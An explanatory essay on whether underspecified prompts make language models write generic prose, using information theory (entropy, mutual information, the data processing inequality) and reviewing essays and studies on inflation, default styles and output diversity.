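# Do Short Prompts Make Language Models Write in a Generic Default Voice?

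## How a language model turns a prompt into prose

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, following statistical patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the program returns a reply. Many prompts are short. Someone who types "write a blog post about sleep" hasn't chosen an audience, claim, tone or length, but the resulting post has all four. An *underspecified prompt* is one that leaves open choices that matter to the result, and *infill* is the process by which the model makes those choices. In *Why AI can't take over creative writing* (2025), the computer scientist Poole points out that a model that has to return more detail than it received must make up the rest, which may or may not be what the writer wanted.

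Readers often call the prose that short prompts produce generic, but they disagree about why. The popular explanation is that a short prompt carries too little information, so the model must fall back on its most probable voice. A rival explanation is that the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also gives it a *default voice*, the style it writes in when nothing in the prompt asks for another. Others think the default voice is real but that a little context is enough to change it. Judging between these views requires a few ideas from probability and information theory.

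### Tokens and probabilities

The basic idea appeared in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), before any computer could make good use of it. The paper treated written English as a process that picks one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the symbols already picked. Shannon produced samples by hand. He opened a book at random, noted a word, found the same word on another page, copied the word that followed it, and repeated the process with the new word. One sample contains the passable run "attack on an English writer that the character of this" before it becomes incoherent.

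A modern model works on the same principle with far more context than one preceding word. Its symbols are *tokens*, which are mostly whole words and otherwise fragments of words or punctuation. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. At each step a neural network reads everything in front of it and gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$, the token's *logit*. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

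$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text $y$ given a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If "The" has probability 0.2 as the first token of a reply, and "night" has probability 0.1 after "The", then the reply opens with "The night" with probability 0.02. These products shrink fast because each added token multiplies the number of possible sequences. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of twenty tokens.

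The $x$ in these formulas can be much longer than what the user typed. Hydari and Iqbal note that a model's context may also include system instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier conversation, documents retrieved by a search, and the output of tools. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, write this as the same kind of product in two stages, first the reasoning tokens given the question, then the answer tokens given the question and the reasoning. Even when a request is only six words long, the final prose may therefore also depend on several hundred words that the user never wrote.

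### Measuring uncertainty

Suppose that after "The night was" a model gives "dark" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.25 and "long" 0.25, and rules out everything else. The *surprisal* of a word measures how unexpected it is:

$$h(w) = -\log_2 p(w)$$

"Dark" has a surprisal of 1 bit, and the other two words have 2 bits each. *Entropy* is the average surprisal, where each word counts in proportion to its probability:

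$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

Shannon introduced the quantity as a measure of how much "choice" goes into a selection, or how uncertain an observer is of the outcome. It is zero when one word is certain. For three words, it is highest when all three are equally likely, at about 1.58 bits. Some authors use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the example comes to 1.04 nats. The same formula applies to whole replies, but the sum covers every possible text instead of three words.

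*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. For example, a hint might reveal whether the next word concerns light. Half the time it does, and the word must be "dark". Otherwise the word is equally likely to be "cold" or "long", which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the hint removes 1 of the original 1.5 bits. With prompts as $X$ and texts as $Y$, mutual information measures how far prompts narrow down texts on average across a population of prompts, though any single prompt may narrow them down much more or much less.

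The last quantity compares two distributions. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how badly a distribution $Q$ stands in for a distribution $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The KL divergence $D(P\|Q)$ is the average extra surprisal for someone who expects $Q$ when the words come from $P$. Suppose $P is the example above and $Q$ gives more probability to the most likely word, with 0.8 for "dark" and 0.1 for each of the others. Then $D(P\|Q)$ is about 0.32 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.28 bits, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the direction of the comparison has to be clear.

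The direction of the divergence also matters in training. Aboulalaâ (2026) shows in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that standard training on text minimises the divergence from the corpus to the model, which amounts to making the corpus as probable as possible under the model. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for something that does occur approaches zero. A model fresh from this training therefore gives at least a little probability to nearly everything, including nonsense.

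### Picking a token

At each step, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate operation, *decoding*, uses these probabilities to choose one token, and it can be done in several ways.

*Greedy choice* always takes the most probable token, so "The night was" always continues with "dark". *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "dark" comes out half the time. Poole compares this to drawing words from a hat that holds more copies of the likelier words. The most probable output of a distribution is its *mode*, and sampling hardly ever produces it unless the text is very short.

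*Temperature*, written $T$, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw by dividing every logit:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities of the three words change from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the entropy drops to 1.25 bits. At $T = 2$ they are 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29, with an entropy of 1.56 bits. The ranking stays the same at any temperature, but the gaps change. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows sample outputs from the open model Qwen3 14B. Asked for an unconventional cat name, the model produced some version of "Sir Whiskerflame" in all three draws at a temperature of 0.2. Three draws at 1.4 produced "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews".

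Temperature alone never removes a token from the running, which is a problem for long texts. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens the chance of drawing at least one of them is then practically 100 percent, and everything after it has to continue from the mistake. *Truncation* deals with this by deleting the improbable tokens and rescaling the rest. There are three common rules:

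- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

Top-k is the crudest, because the right number of candidates depends on the text so far. A $k$ of 40 admits 39 bad candidates after "The capital of France is", which has one sensible continuation, but may exclude good ones after "The story begins with". Top-p and min-p adapt to the shape of the distribution. In the three-word example, top-p at 0.9 keeps all three words, while min-p at 0.6 sets the minimum probability at 0.3 and keeps only "dark".

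### Base models and assistants

Developers usually train a model in two stages. *Pre-training* on massive amounts of varied data produces a *base model*, and *post-training* refines it for use (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A base model only continues text. Given "Write a poem about AI", it may continue with a poem or with more exercises, as if the prompt came from a school worksheet. Post-training makes a direct reply the likely continuation. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns form by imitating example answers. In preference tuning, it learns taste from a trained model that judges answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program such as a unit test checks the answers. Post-training changes the probabilities but not the decoding loop, and it tends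 to narrow the range of a model's answers. A base model's probabilities roughly reflect what is likely to come next in the kind of text that people have written, while an assistant's also reflect what the developers rewarded.

### Two kinds of open prompt

A prompt can be open because its meaning is unclear. It can also be perfectly clear and still have endless good answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, keep these apart by sorting prompts along two axes, one for how well the prompt specifies what it wants and one for how many valid answers exist. The examples are theirs:

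| | Endless valid answers | Limited set of valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Why do people lie?" | "Which continent is the most diverse?" |
| Clear request | "Write a poem about AI." | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." |

The question about lying could call for an answer from psychology, sociology or philosophy. The answer to the one about continents depends on what "diverse" means. The request for a poem about AI is clear, but countless different poems would satisfy it. Kirsten and colleagues use "underspecified" only for the upper row. The wider sense given earlier is more useful for questions of style, since the poem request also leaves form, tone and length to the model.

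The two kinds of openness need different remedies. The user can clarify "diverse" with one word, but no single fact settles which poem to write, and the user may have no particular poem in mind. The border between the two kinds is less firm than it looks in the table, because it depends on what counts as an answer. Kirsten and colleagues place "Write a short story about a well-known chemist" in the upper right cell because they count only which chemist the story is about, but the set of answers would be endless if they counted stories.

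Kirsten and colleagues had the model GPT-4o label 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. It marked more than 75 percent as underspecified, judging that 288 had several valid answers and another 89 had infinitely many. The sample includes only English questions of 15 to 100 characters that end in a question mark, which excludes most requests to write something. The paper reports a human check of its other experiments, but not of these labels. The result suggests that most short questions are underspecified, but it is at best weak evidence about short writing requests.

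### Three meanings of "generic"

People who complain that a model's prose is generic may have any of three faults in mind.

Low *output diversity* means that repeated answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Researchers measure it by sending one prompt many times. Kirsten and colleagues sent "Write a short article about a well-known physicist" a hundred times to each of ten models, and Llama 4 Scout wrote about Stephen Hawking every time. Across 36 prompts of this type, ten tries yielded between 1.9 and 4 different people on average, depending on the model. Answers can also differ in wording but share the same content. When asked for a story about a well-known chemist, Gemini 3 Flash produced "The Father of Modern Chemistry" at a temperature of 1.0 and "The Man Who Relabeled the World" at 1.5. Both were about Antoine Lavoisier, so a test would have found some diversity if it compared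 only the phrasing but none if it compared only the names.

A different complaint is that models overuse certain features compared with human writers. If a phrase appears in one in fifty human essays but in half of a model's, readers will soon recognise it. Measuring overuse requires comparing the model's prose with human writing of the same kind, and the result depends on whose writing is included.

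The third fault is low *stylistic fidelity*, which means that the prose does not match a given author's style. This bothers a novelist who wants help with a chapter. According to Poole, a model produces what a random person who had written the preceding text would write next, and "most creative writers do not want what a random person would write". Stylistic fidelity is measured against a sample of one author's work, so a model can write normal human prose and still lack it.

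Evidence for one of these faults is not evidence for the others. A model could tell a hundred different stories and end each with the same kind of sentence, showing high diversity and heavy overuse. It could also return the same ordinary paragraph a hundred times, with no diversity and no overused features. A perfect imitation of a mannered author would score high on fidelity but overuse features compared with human writing in general, because the author does. A model that matched the full variety of human prose and used every feature at its human rate might still never sound like the person who typed the prompt.

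## The view that short prompts inflate into generic prose

The popular explanation for generic AI prose is that a finished text involves far more decisions than the prompt specifies, so the model has to make most of them, and it makes them in the most ordinary way. Essayists and programmers have spread this view more than researchers have, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### Ten thousand choices against a hundred

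In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), a New Yorker essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang describes art as the result of many choices. A fiction writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not, so a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices. Someone who writes a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program has to supply the rest. It can average the choices that other writers have made in text on the internet, but Chiang argues that this yields the least interesting choices possible, which is why the result is so often bland. It can also imitate a particular writer on request, but then the result is derivative.

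Chiang thinks the small choices in writing matter as well as the large ones, such as the premise and the plot. If someone replaced every sentence of a good thriller with another of the same meaning, the book would probably be less entertaining. Novelists often meet people who offer them an idea in return for half the proceeds, and Chiang thinks users who expect a premise to become a novel make the same mistake of treating everything after the idea as mere execution.

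Chiang allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller wrote detailed prompts for the image generator DALL-E 2, revised the results repeatedly, and generated more than a hundred thousand images to get twenty for an exhibition. A writing program might similarly take a hundred thousand words of prompts and return a different hundred thousand words as a novel, and its user could perhaps deserve to be called the author. But companies have little reason to build such a program, because existing ones appeal to users by returning far more than they put in.

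The numbers are rough, as Chiang says, and words are a poor unit for counting choices. The word "sonnet" in a prompt sets the number of lines and affects nearly every word of the poem, while grammar largely determines many of the words in a finished story. A better count would change the hundred-to-one ratio but still leave a large gap, because a hundred words cannot determine every sentence of a long story.

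It is harder to show that the model's choices are bland than that it makes most of them. A magazine editor who commissions a story with a hundred-word brief makes as few choices as someone writing a short prompt, yet we wouldn't expect a good novelist to respond with something bland. The argument therefore needs a second premise about whoever makes the remaining choices. Chiang suggests that a model has no experience to draw on and no intention to communicate, but that would apply to long prompts as well. He also suggests that a model averages. However, a model that samples picks one word at a time, and it can't write an average of "dark" and "cold". A long series of likely words might still read as ordinary prose, but that would need its own argument.

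Much of the essay is also about credit. Someone who types one sentence about a knight and a dragon can't claim the resulting picture as their own work, however good it is. A reader can accept that point and still doubt that short prompts lead to generic prose.

### Padding and the request for the prompt

Chiang also imagines a worker who has a model turn a bulleted list into a document, which the reader then has a model turn back into a bulleted list. A year later the programmer Laurence Tratt named this pattern in *LLM Inflation* (2025). In Tratt's example, Bob needs a new computer, and his employer requires a four-paragraph business case. Bob asks a model to write one that explains why he needs to replace his "old, slow computer". His manager has a model summarise the four dense paragraphs in one sentence, learns that Bob's computer is old and slow and makes him unproductive, and approves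 the request. This is the reverse of data compression, because Bob's model lengthens the message before he sends it and his manager's model shortens it again.

The story makes it plausible that the four paragraphs held nothing the manager needed beyond what Bob had typed, but it doesn't establish this, because the manager asked for one sentence and would have received one even if Bob had written four paragraphs full of hard facts. Tratt, who reports seeing the pattern several times in very different settings, calls the models "wonderful tools" and blames workplaces that reward length. Length is also separate from voice, since a model could pad Bob's request in the style of a Victorian ghost story and produce an email that was inflated but not generic.

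Some readers would rather see the prompt. The computer scientist Clayton Ramsey argues for this in the essay *I'd rather read the prompt*. *The human input is more interesting*, a short blog post about the essay, lists Ramsey's three reasons why people let a model write for them: they don't care enough, they believe the model writes better, or nobody was going to read the text anyway. Ramsey objects that the output "has less substance than the prompt" and that the point of creative work is to share one's own experience. The first objection makes more sense if "substance" means what the author knows or wants to say, which the model's additions can bury. Taken literally, it is odd, since the output usually repeats the prompt's content and adds to it.

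*just posting some prompts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects similar requests. Byrne Hobart wants authors to share the prompt so that ChatGPT can write the essay around the reader's own interests. This works if the author published the model's first output, because any reader with the same model could do the same. But if the author chose one draft out of fifty or rewrote half of it, those decisions, like Miller's choice of twenty images, aren't in the prompt. Jacob Falkovich concedes that models write well enough when a user tells them exactly what to say, to whom and how, including the structure of the argument and the writer's personal connection to it, but thinks a writer who has worked all that out should publish the instructions. On this view thin prompts are at fault, though it remains unclear how much a prompt must contain to avoid the problem.

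Software developers have a rule of thumb that ties the quality of a model's output to its length relative to the input. Coyier quotes it from the developer Laurie Voss in *What I've learned about writing AI apps so far*. Voss says a model will probably be great at turning a large amount of text into a smaller amount and so-so at producing roughly the same amount. His advice on getting a model to produce more text than it received is to "forget about it".

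Voss offered the rule in early 2025 as practical advice, without testing it, and it may fit newer models less well. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to models that include Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, states that the latest ones usually produce usable presentations and visual documents on the first try. Its sample prompt for a presentation is two sentences long. However, Anthropic is describing its own product, and a usable presentation may still look like every other one. The rule could therefore be outdated about quality but still correct that short prompts produce similar results.

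### Why undirected web pages look alike

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has also described a mechanism, which the count of choices lacks, although for web design rather than prose. The fullest account is in an article on improving web design with reusable instructions, which circulates in Chinese as *通过 Claude Skills 提升前端设计质量*. When a user asks for a landing page without giving any direction, a language model almost always picks the typeface Inter, a purple gradient on white, and very little animation. The article attributes this to "distributional convergence", meaning that safe designs that work anywhere and offend nobody dominate the web pages in the training data, and without direction Claude samples from these high-probability designs.

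*Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025) gives a remedy, a prompt of about 400 tokens on typefaces, colours, motion and backgrounds. The prompt tells Claude that it tends towards generic, "on distribution" results, and rules out the typeface Inter and purple gradients. It also has to warn against Space Grotesk, another typeface that Claude keeps choosing across different pages. The account would predict this, since a model that can't use the most common choice would turn to the next most common one.

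The *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark*, a small independent test, gives some idea of how strong the tendency is. Claude built ten pages from prompts that named only a type of page, such as a landing page for a coffee shop, and eight of the ten used the typeface Inter. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the pages, each in two roles. Their average score for originality was 4.6 out of 10, ranging from 6.5 for a personal blog to 3.0 for a settings page. The writing on the pages was rated more favourably, with 13 of 60 verdicts calling it generic, 19 specific and 28 mixed. Few people want an original settings page, however, and the prompts asked for a "polished and production-ready" page, which pushes towards convention. The test also had no human designs from the same prompts for comparison.

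The default style of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, fits the explanation less well. According to Anthropic, the model consistently uses cream backgrounds, serif headlines, italics for emphasis, and a terracotta or amber accent. Instructions such as "make it clean and minimal" tend to move it to another fixed palette instead of producing variety, whereas specifying a concrete alternative works reliably. This style differs greatly from the earlier default of Inter on a purple gradient. If undirected designs simply reflected the most common choices on the web, successive models from one company should have similar defaults, unless the web or the company's selection from it had changed greatly in between. Something specific to the model, such as its post-training, may have set the style.

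A short brief also gives the model more to work with than the default designs suggest. skills.sh's *Frontend Design*, a later set of instructions for Claude, bases distinctive visual choices on the subject's industry, materials and vocabulary, so a toy for girls aged 8 to 11 should look nothing like a dashboard for financial analysts. A few words are enough to name either subject. If the designs for both come out alike, the model didn't use information that was in the brief, so lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

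### Shrinking and regrowing advertisements

Some critics describe stock phrases in AI prose as "expansion artifacts", marks left by expanding a short prompt into a longer text, much as heavy compression leaves blocky patches in a photograph. The analogy is imperfect because a story written from a prompt has no original to compare it with, unlike a compressed photograph.

In *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) used 1,045 advertising ideas from the database of 55mV Research Lab as originals and had six models shorten them: GPT-4o, GPT-5 in its main and Thinking versions, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The strongest setting removed about 95 percent of the detail and left one or two sentences. In one idea, people disguised as trees hid around parked cars and scared passers-by to show that sensors notice what drivers can't. It was shortened to "Car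 sensors detect what you can't see."

The same models then expanded the short versions in three steps, each building on the last, until the text was about as long as the original. In the plain condition a model had only the short version, while in the other it also received three or four short cues that a model had extracted from the original, such as an image, an emotional detail or a slogan. The researchers ran everything three times at a temperature of 0.7, and the scores hardly varied between runs.

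They compared each result with the original in four ways. *Word overlap* runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. It compares only weighted word counts, according to the paper's appendix, so a faithful paraphrase in new words would score low, although Keon and colleagues present it in their main text as a measure of meaning. *METEOR* also measures overlap, but it allows for synonyms and penalizes scrambled order. *Entropy* here is calculated from the word counts within a single text and is higher when the text repeats itself less. The fourth measure is the share of four-word sequences that the two texts do not have in common. The table gives the first three measures for the full-length expansions, along with the word overlap of the short versions they were expanded from.

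| Model | Overlap, short version | Overlap, plain | Overlap, with cues | METEOR, plain | METEOR, with cues | Entropy, plain | Entropy, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 6.07 | 5.85 |
| GPT-5 main | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 5.97 | 6.10 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 6.20 | 6.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 5.89 | 5.81 |
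| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 5.60 | 5.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 6.11 | 6.13 |

The original ads had an average entropy of 5.31 bits. In the plain condition, 99 to 100 percent of four-word sequences were unshared, compared with 95 to 99 percent with cues. Keon and colleagues conclude that plain expansion produces new wording but does not restore the ads' originality, while cues partly restore it. They also conclude that models without guidance "drift towards mediocrity".

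### What a lost metaphor can show

The plain expansions could hardly have scored well. "Car sensors detect what you can't see" doesn't suggest people dressed as trees, and even a brilliant copywriter who had never seen the original wouldn't think of them. Many other good advertisements fit that sentence. One with a better idea than the tree people would share as few words with the original as a dull one would, so a low score shows only that the model failed to guess what someone had deleted. For four of the six models, the full-length text had lower word overlap with the original than the short version did, as expected when a writer adds new material.

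The experiment did not have human writers expand the same sentences under the same instructions. If copywriters also scored around 0.27, the score would reflect the missing information rather than a trait of models. With human texts, researchers could also make a fairer comparison by checking whether ten people given the car-sensor sentence produce more varied ideas than ten runs of a model, and whether judges who don't know the source prefer one set.

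The name of the paper points to a related problem. Francis Galton found in the 1880s that very tall parents tend to have children who are closer to average height. Keon and colleagues take this as a model for outputs that converge on safe phrases, but regression to the mean doesn't imply convergence. Let $X$ be how unusual an original ad is and $Y$ how unusual its regrown version is, both in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of $r$ between them:

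$$Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

Here $E$ is random variation, independent of $X$, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If $r$ is 0.5, ads two standard deviations above average come back, on average, only one above it. Yet the variance of $Y$ is $r^2 + (1 - r^2) = 1$, the same as before, because some ordinary ads come back as unusual ones. The lab had also selected its ideas for creative richness, and high scorers tend to fall back toward the average under any imperfect process, including human rewriting. To show convergence, the researchers would have to find that the regrown ads are more like each other than the originals were, but all four of their measures compare each ad only with its own original.

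The entropy figures are weak evidence as well. A text of $n$ words can't have an entropy above $\log_2 n$, so shorter texts score lower almost automatically. The car-sensor sentence has seven words, all different, so it reaches the maximum for its length, 2.81 bits. Entropy fell from 5.31 bits in the originals to between 3.3 and 4.2 in the short versions. Keon and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety, but cutting any text to a sentence or two would have much the same effect. They also report that cues raised entropy in the expansions, but in their results it rose for three models and fell for three.

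The cues raised word overlap for every model, from an average of about 0.27 to about 0.37. But the cues were phrases from the original, and the researchers instructed the model to preserve their meaning, so greater overlap with the original was close to guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge this information advantage. A better control would use equally specific cues from another source, such as new details written by a copywriter, and ask judges whether the ads improved. That would test whether specific cues help even when they don't reveal part of the original.

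The ideas the models added give better support for the inflation view. Keon and colleagues sampled 100 plain expansions and sorted the new ideas by type. Metaphors made up 71 percent, emotional ideas 12.5 percent, visual ideas 11.3 percent and slogans 5.2 percent. Across all 1,045 ads, phrases such as "whisper secrets" and "endless possibilities" recurred in ads for unrelated products. In the paper's appendix, all six models expand an idea about a family of stock cubes, and four of the six texts contain some form of the word "whisper". This evidence of overused features doesn't depend on guessing the original, but it lacks a human rate for comparison, and the instructions may be partly responsible. The cue condition's prompt includes requests for "surprising or expressive details" and "vivid storytelling", and a comment in its code describes it as a mirror of the plain prompt.

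Adding cues didn't prevent inflated prose. One original described a slow film ad about free-range chickens in a sunny field, with birdsong, wind in the trees and no people in sight. Its cues named the field, the chickens, the birdsong and the slogan. The full-length version included all of them, but it was set in "a magical realm" and called each chicken "a feathered troubadour". The cues specified the ad's content but not its tone, and the prompt called for vividness. The experiment didn't test a request for plain prose.

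## What information theory proves about short prompts

The *data processing inequality* is a theorem that limits how much of a message can survive a series of steps. A short prompt holds little of the writer's intent, so the output can't hold much of it either, which limits how closely it can match what the writer had in mind. In a stricter form of the inflation view, the rest of the output must therefore be filler. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because prose can miss the writer's intent without being generic.

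### Intent, prompt and output

Let $Z$ be what the writer has in mind, $X$ the prompt and $Y$ the output. Suppose the prompt is the model's only source of information about the writer. Then anyone who knows $X$ gains nothing from $Z$ when predicting $Y$, and the three form a *Markov chain*, written $Z \to X \to Y$. For such a chain, the inequality is

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;X) \le H(X)$$

The output carries no more of the writer's intent than the prompt did, and the prompt carries no more than its own entropy. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, bases the proof on the chain rule for mutual information, which splits what $X$ and $Y$ jointly reveal about $Z$ in two ways:

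$$I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y \mid X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X \mid Y)$$

The term $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ measures the information the output adds about the intent for someone who already has the prompt. It is zero when $Z \to X \to Y$ is a Markov chain. The last term can't be negative, so $I(Z;Y)$ can't exceed $I(Z;X)$. And $I(Z;X)$ can't exceed $H(X)$, because $I(Z;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$ and the entropy of a text can't be negative.

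For example, a writer might want a poem or an essay, for children or for adults, funny or serious. If the three preferences are independent and each option is equally likely, there are eight combinations and the intent has an entropy of 3 bits. A prompt that mentions only the form conveys 1 bit. The model has to guess the audience and tone, and on average it will get both right a quarter of the time.

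Real preferences are rarely independent. Someone who asks for a eulogy for their father probably wants a first-person text with few jokes that they can read aloud. A short prompt can therefore carry information about preferences it doesn't state, and a better model can infer more of them.

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, build a theory of prompting on the same inequality. They prove that if a family of tasks is too varied for the prompts to tell apart, some error will remain however much data or computing power goes into the model. In their example, a patient's pain lies somewhere on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. Every severity within an interval of width 0.1 produces the same report. If the right treatment varies around the true severity with a standard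 deviation of $\sigma$, a model that aims for the middle of the interval has an average error, measured as a KL divergence, of

$$\frac{0.1^2}{24\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2400\,\sigma^2} \text{ nats}$$

No model of the kind they consider can do better, but the error that remains can still be small. It is about 0.04 nats when $\sigma$ is 0.1.

### Sixty bits against six thousand

To apply the inequality to prose, we need the entropy of English. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated it by having people guess a text one letter at a time. In one passage, the first guess was right for 79 of 102 letters and spaces. Shannon used the numbers of guesses to bound the entropy between 3.2 and 4.0 bits per character without context, and between 0.6 and 1.3 bits with about 100 characters of context. The estimate is usually summarized as one bit per character.

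Language models give similar results. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 stories from Reddit and found an average surprisal of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token. At their figure of three to four characters per token, that is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

At one bit per character, a 60-character prompt contains about 60 bits and a 6,000-character essay contains about 6,000. The prompt could then account for at most 1 percent of the information in the essay, which is similar to the ratio in Chiang's count of choices.

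These figures are uncertain. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four small open models and found that characters become easier to predict as the context grows, up to at least 10,000 characters. Short texts therefore hold more bits per character than long ones. Applying Shannon's limits at each character position gives between 50 and 130 bits for 60 characters of book prose. But prompts are more repetitive than books. If one prompt in a million reads "write a blog post about sleep", its surprisal is only 20 bits. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.74 bits per character for long prose by GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose. At the GPT-5 rate, the essay would hold about 4,400 bits.

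The number of bits in the essay also depends on what the reader already knows. In principle, greedy decoding always produces the same essay from the same prompt. Someone who had the model and the prompt could therefore predict every word, and the essay would hold no information beyond the prompt's 60 bits. The 6,000-bit figure applies to a reader who knows English but has neither the model nor the prompt.

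### What fills the gap

Rearranged, the definition of mutual information splits the entropy of the output into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that the prompt leaves open:

$$H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

When a model samples, the second part comes from its random draws. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes this as a lesser-known counterpart of the data processing inequality: processing destroys information when it maps different messages to the same one, and generates information when it can map one message to any of several. The size of $H(Y \mid X)$ doesn't determine what the model will add beyond the prompt.

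A machine that returns the same bland paragraph for every prompt has zero entropy in its output, which carries none of the writer's intent. A second machine might write about the requested topic in a voice drawn at random from 1,024 rare ones, such as a ship's log or a seventeenth-century sermon. The draw adds 10 bits of variation that carry no information about what the writer wanted. Both machines satisfy the inequality, though few readers would call the second machine's writing generic.

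The inequality therefore supports only one of the three complaints about generic prose, low stylistic fidelity. If neither the prompt nor anything else available to the model reveals the writer's style, the model can match it only by luck. Like Chiang's argument, this one needs a further premise to show that outputs resemble each other or overuse certain features. Here, the premise must be about the shape of $p(y \mid x)$.

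The amount of entropy alone doesn't establish that premise. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) defines a measure of the total uncertainty in a model's reply, including its length, and converts it into an effective number of complete texts. An entropy of 20 bits corresponds to about a million equally likely texts, whether they are in a million different voices or are all paraphrases of one advice column.

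In the pain example, the model does best by aiming for the middle because its prediction is restricted to a single bell curve of fixed width, so the example does not supply the premise. Suppose a prompt leaves open whether the writer wants a comic monologue or a formal report, each with probability one half. The prediction with the lowest average KL divergence is an even mixture of the two, and that average is exactly the 1 bit that the prompt left out. Each draw from the mixture is either a comic monologue or a formal report, not a compromise between them.

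The result changes if the model is rewarded for pleasing each user. Suppose 60 percent of the people who type a certain prompt want a friendly advice column, and 10 percent want each of four other styles. A model that samples styles in these proportions satisfies $0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2$, or 40 percent, of them. A model that always writes the advice column satisfies 60 percent. With such a reward, uncertainty about the user pushes the model towards one popular default. This would complete the argument, but it requires a premise about what developers reward in training, which doesn't follow from information theory.

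### Vague prompts and maximum entropy

At maximum entropy, every token would be equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 15.6 bits per token, against the 3.7 bits that Zhong and colleagues measured for fiction, and the output would be gibberish. In a popular version of the argument, *The Probability Theory of Prompts*, the pseudonymous blogger blobxiaoyao (2026) mistakenly writes that a very short or vague prompt puts the model in "a state of maximum entropy", so that it samples the most mediocre and average paths in its training data. Even if "maximum entropy" means only an even spread over sensible replies, the replies would vary as much as sensible replies can, so the model would not favor mediocre ones.

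The post also includes a simulation with invented probabilities, in which text starts in a "generic" state and may move to a "technical" or a "code" state. After five steps, the chance that the text is still generic is 18 percent. Text in the simulation therefore usually stops being generic on its own, although blobxiaoyao presents the 18 percent as alarmingly high.

Real models can be far from maximum entropy when a prompt leaves the choice open. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave outcomes for chance events such as die rolls and card draws. When the prompt didn't specify fair odds, the entropy was always lower than for an even spread. One result for playing cards was below half a bit, compared with 5.7 bits for an even spread over 52 cards. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a post-trained model given an open prompt such as "Think of a food"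 tends to commit to a topic before writing its first word.

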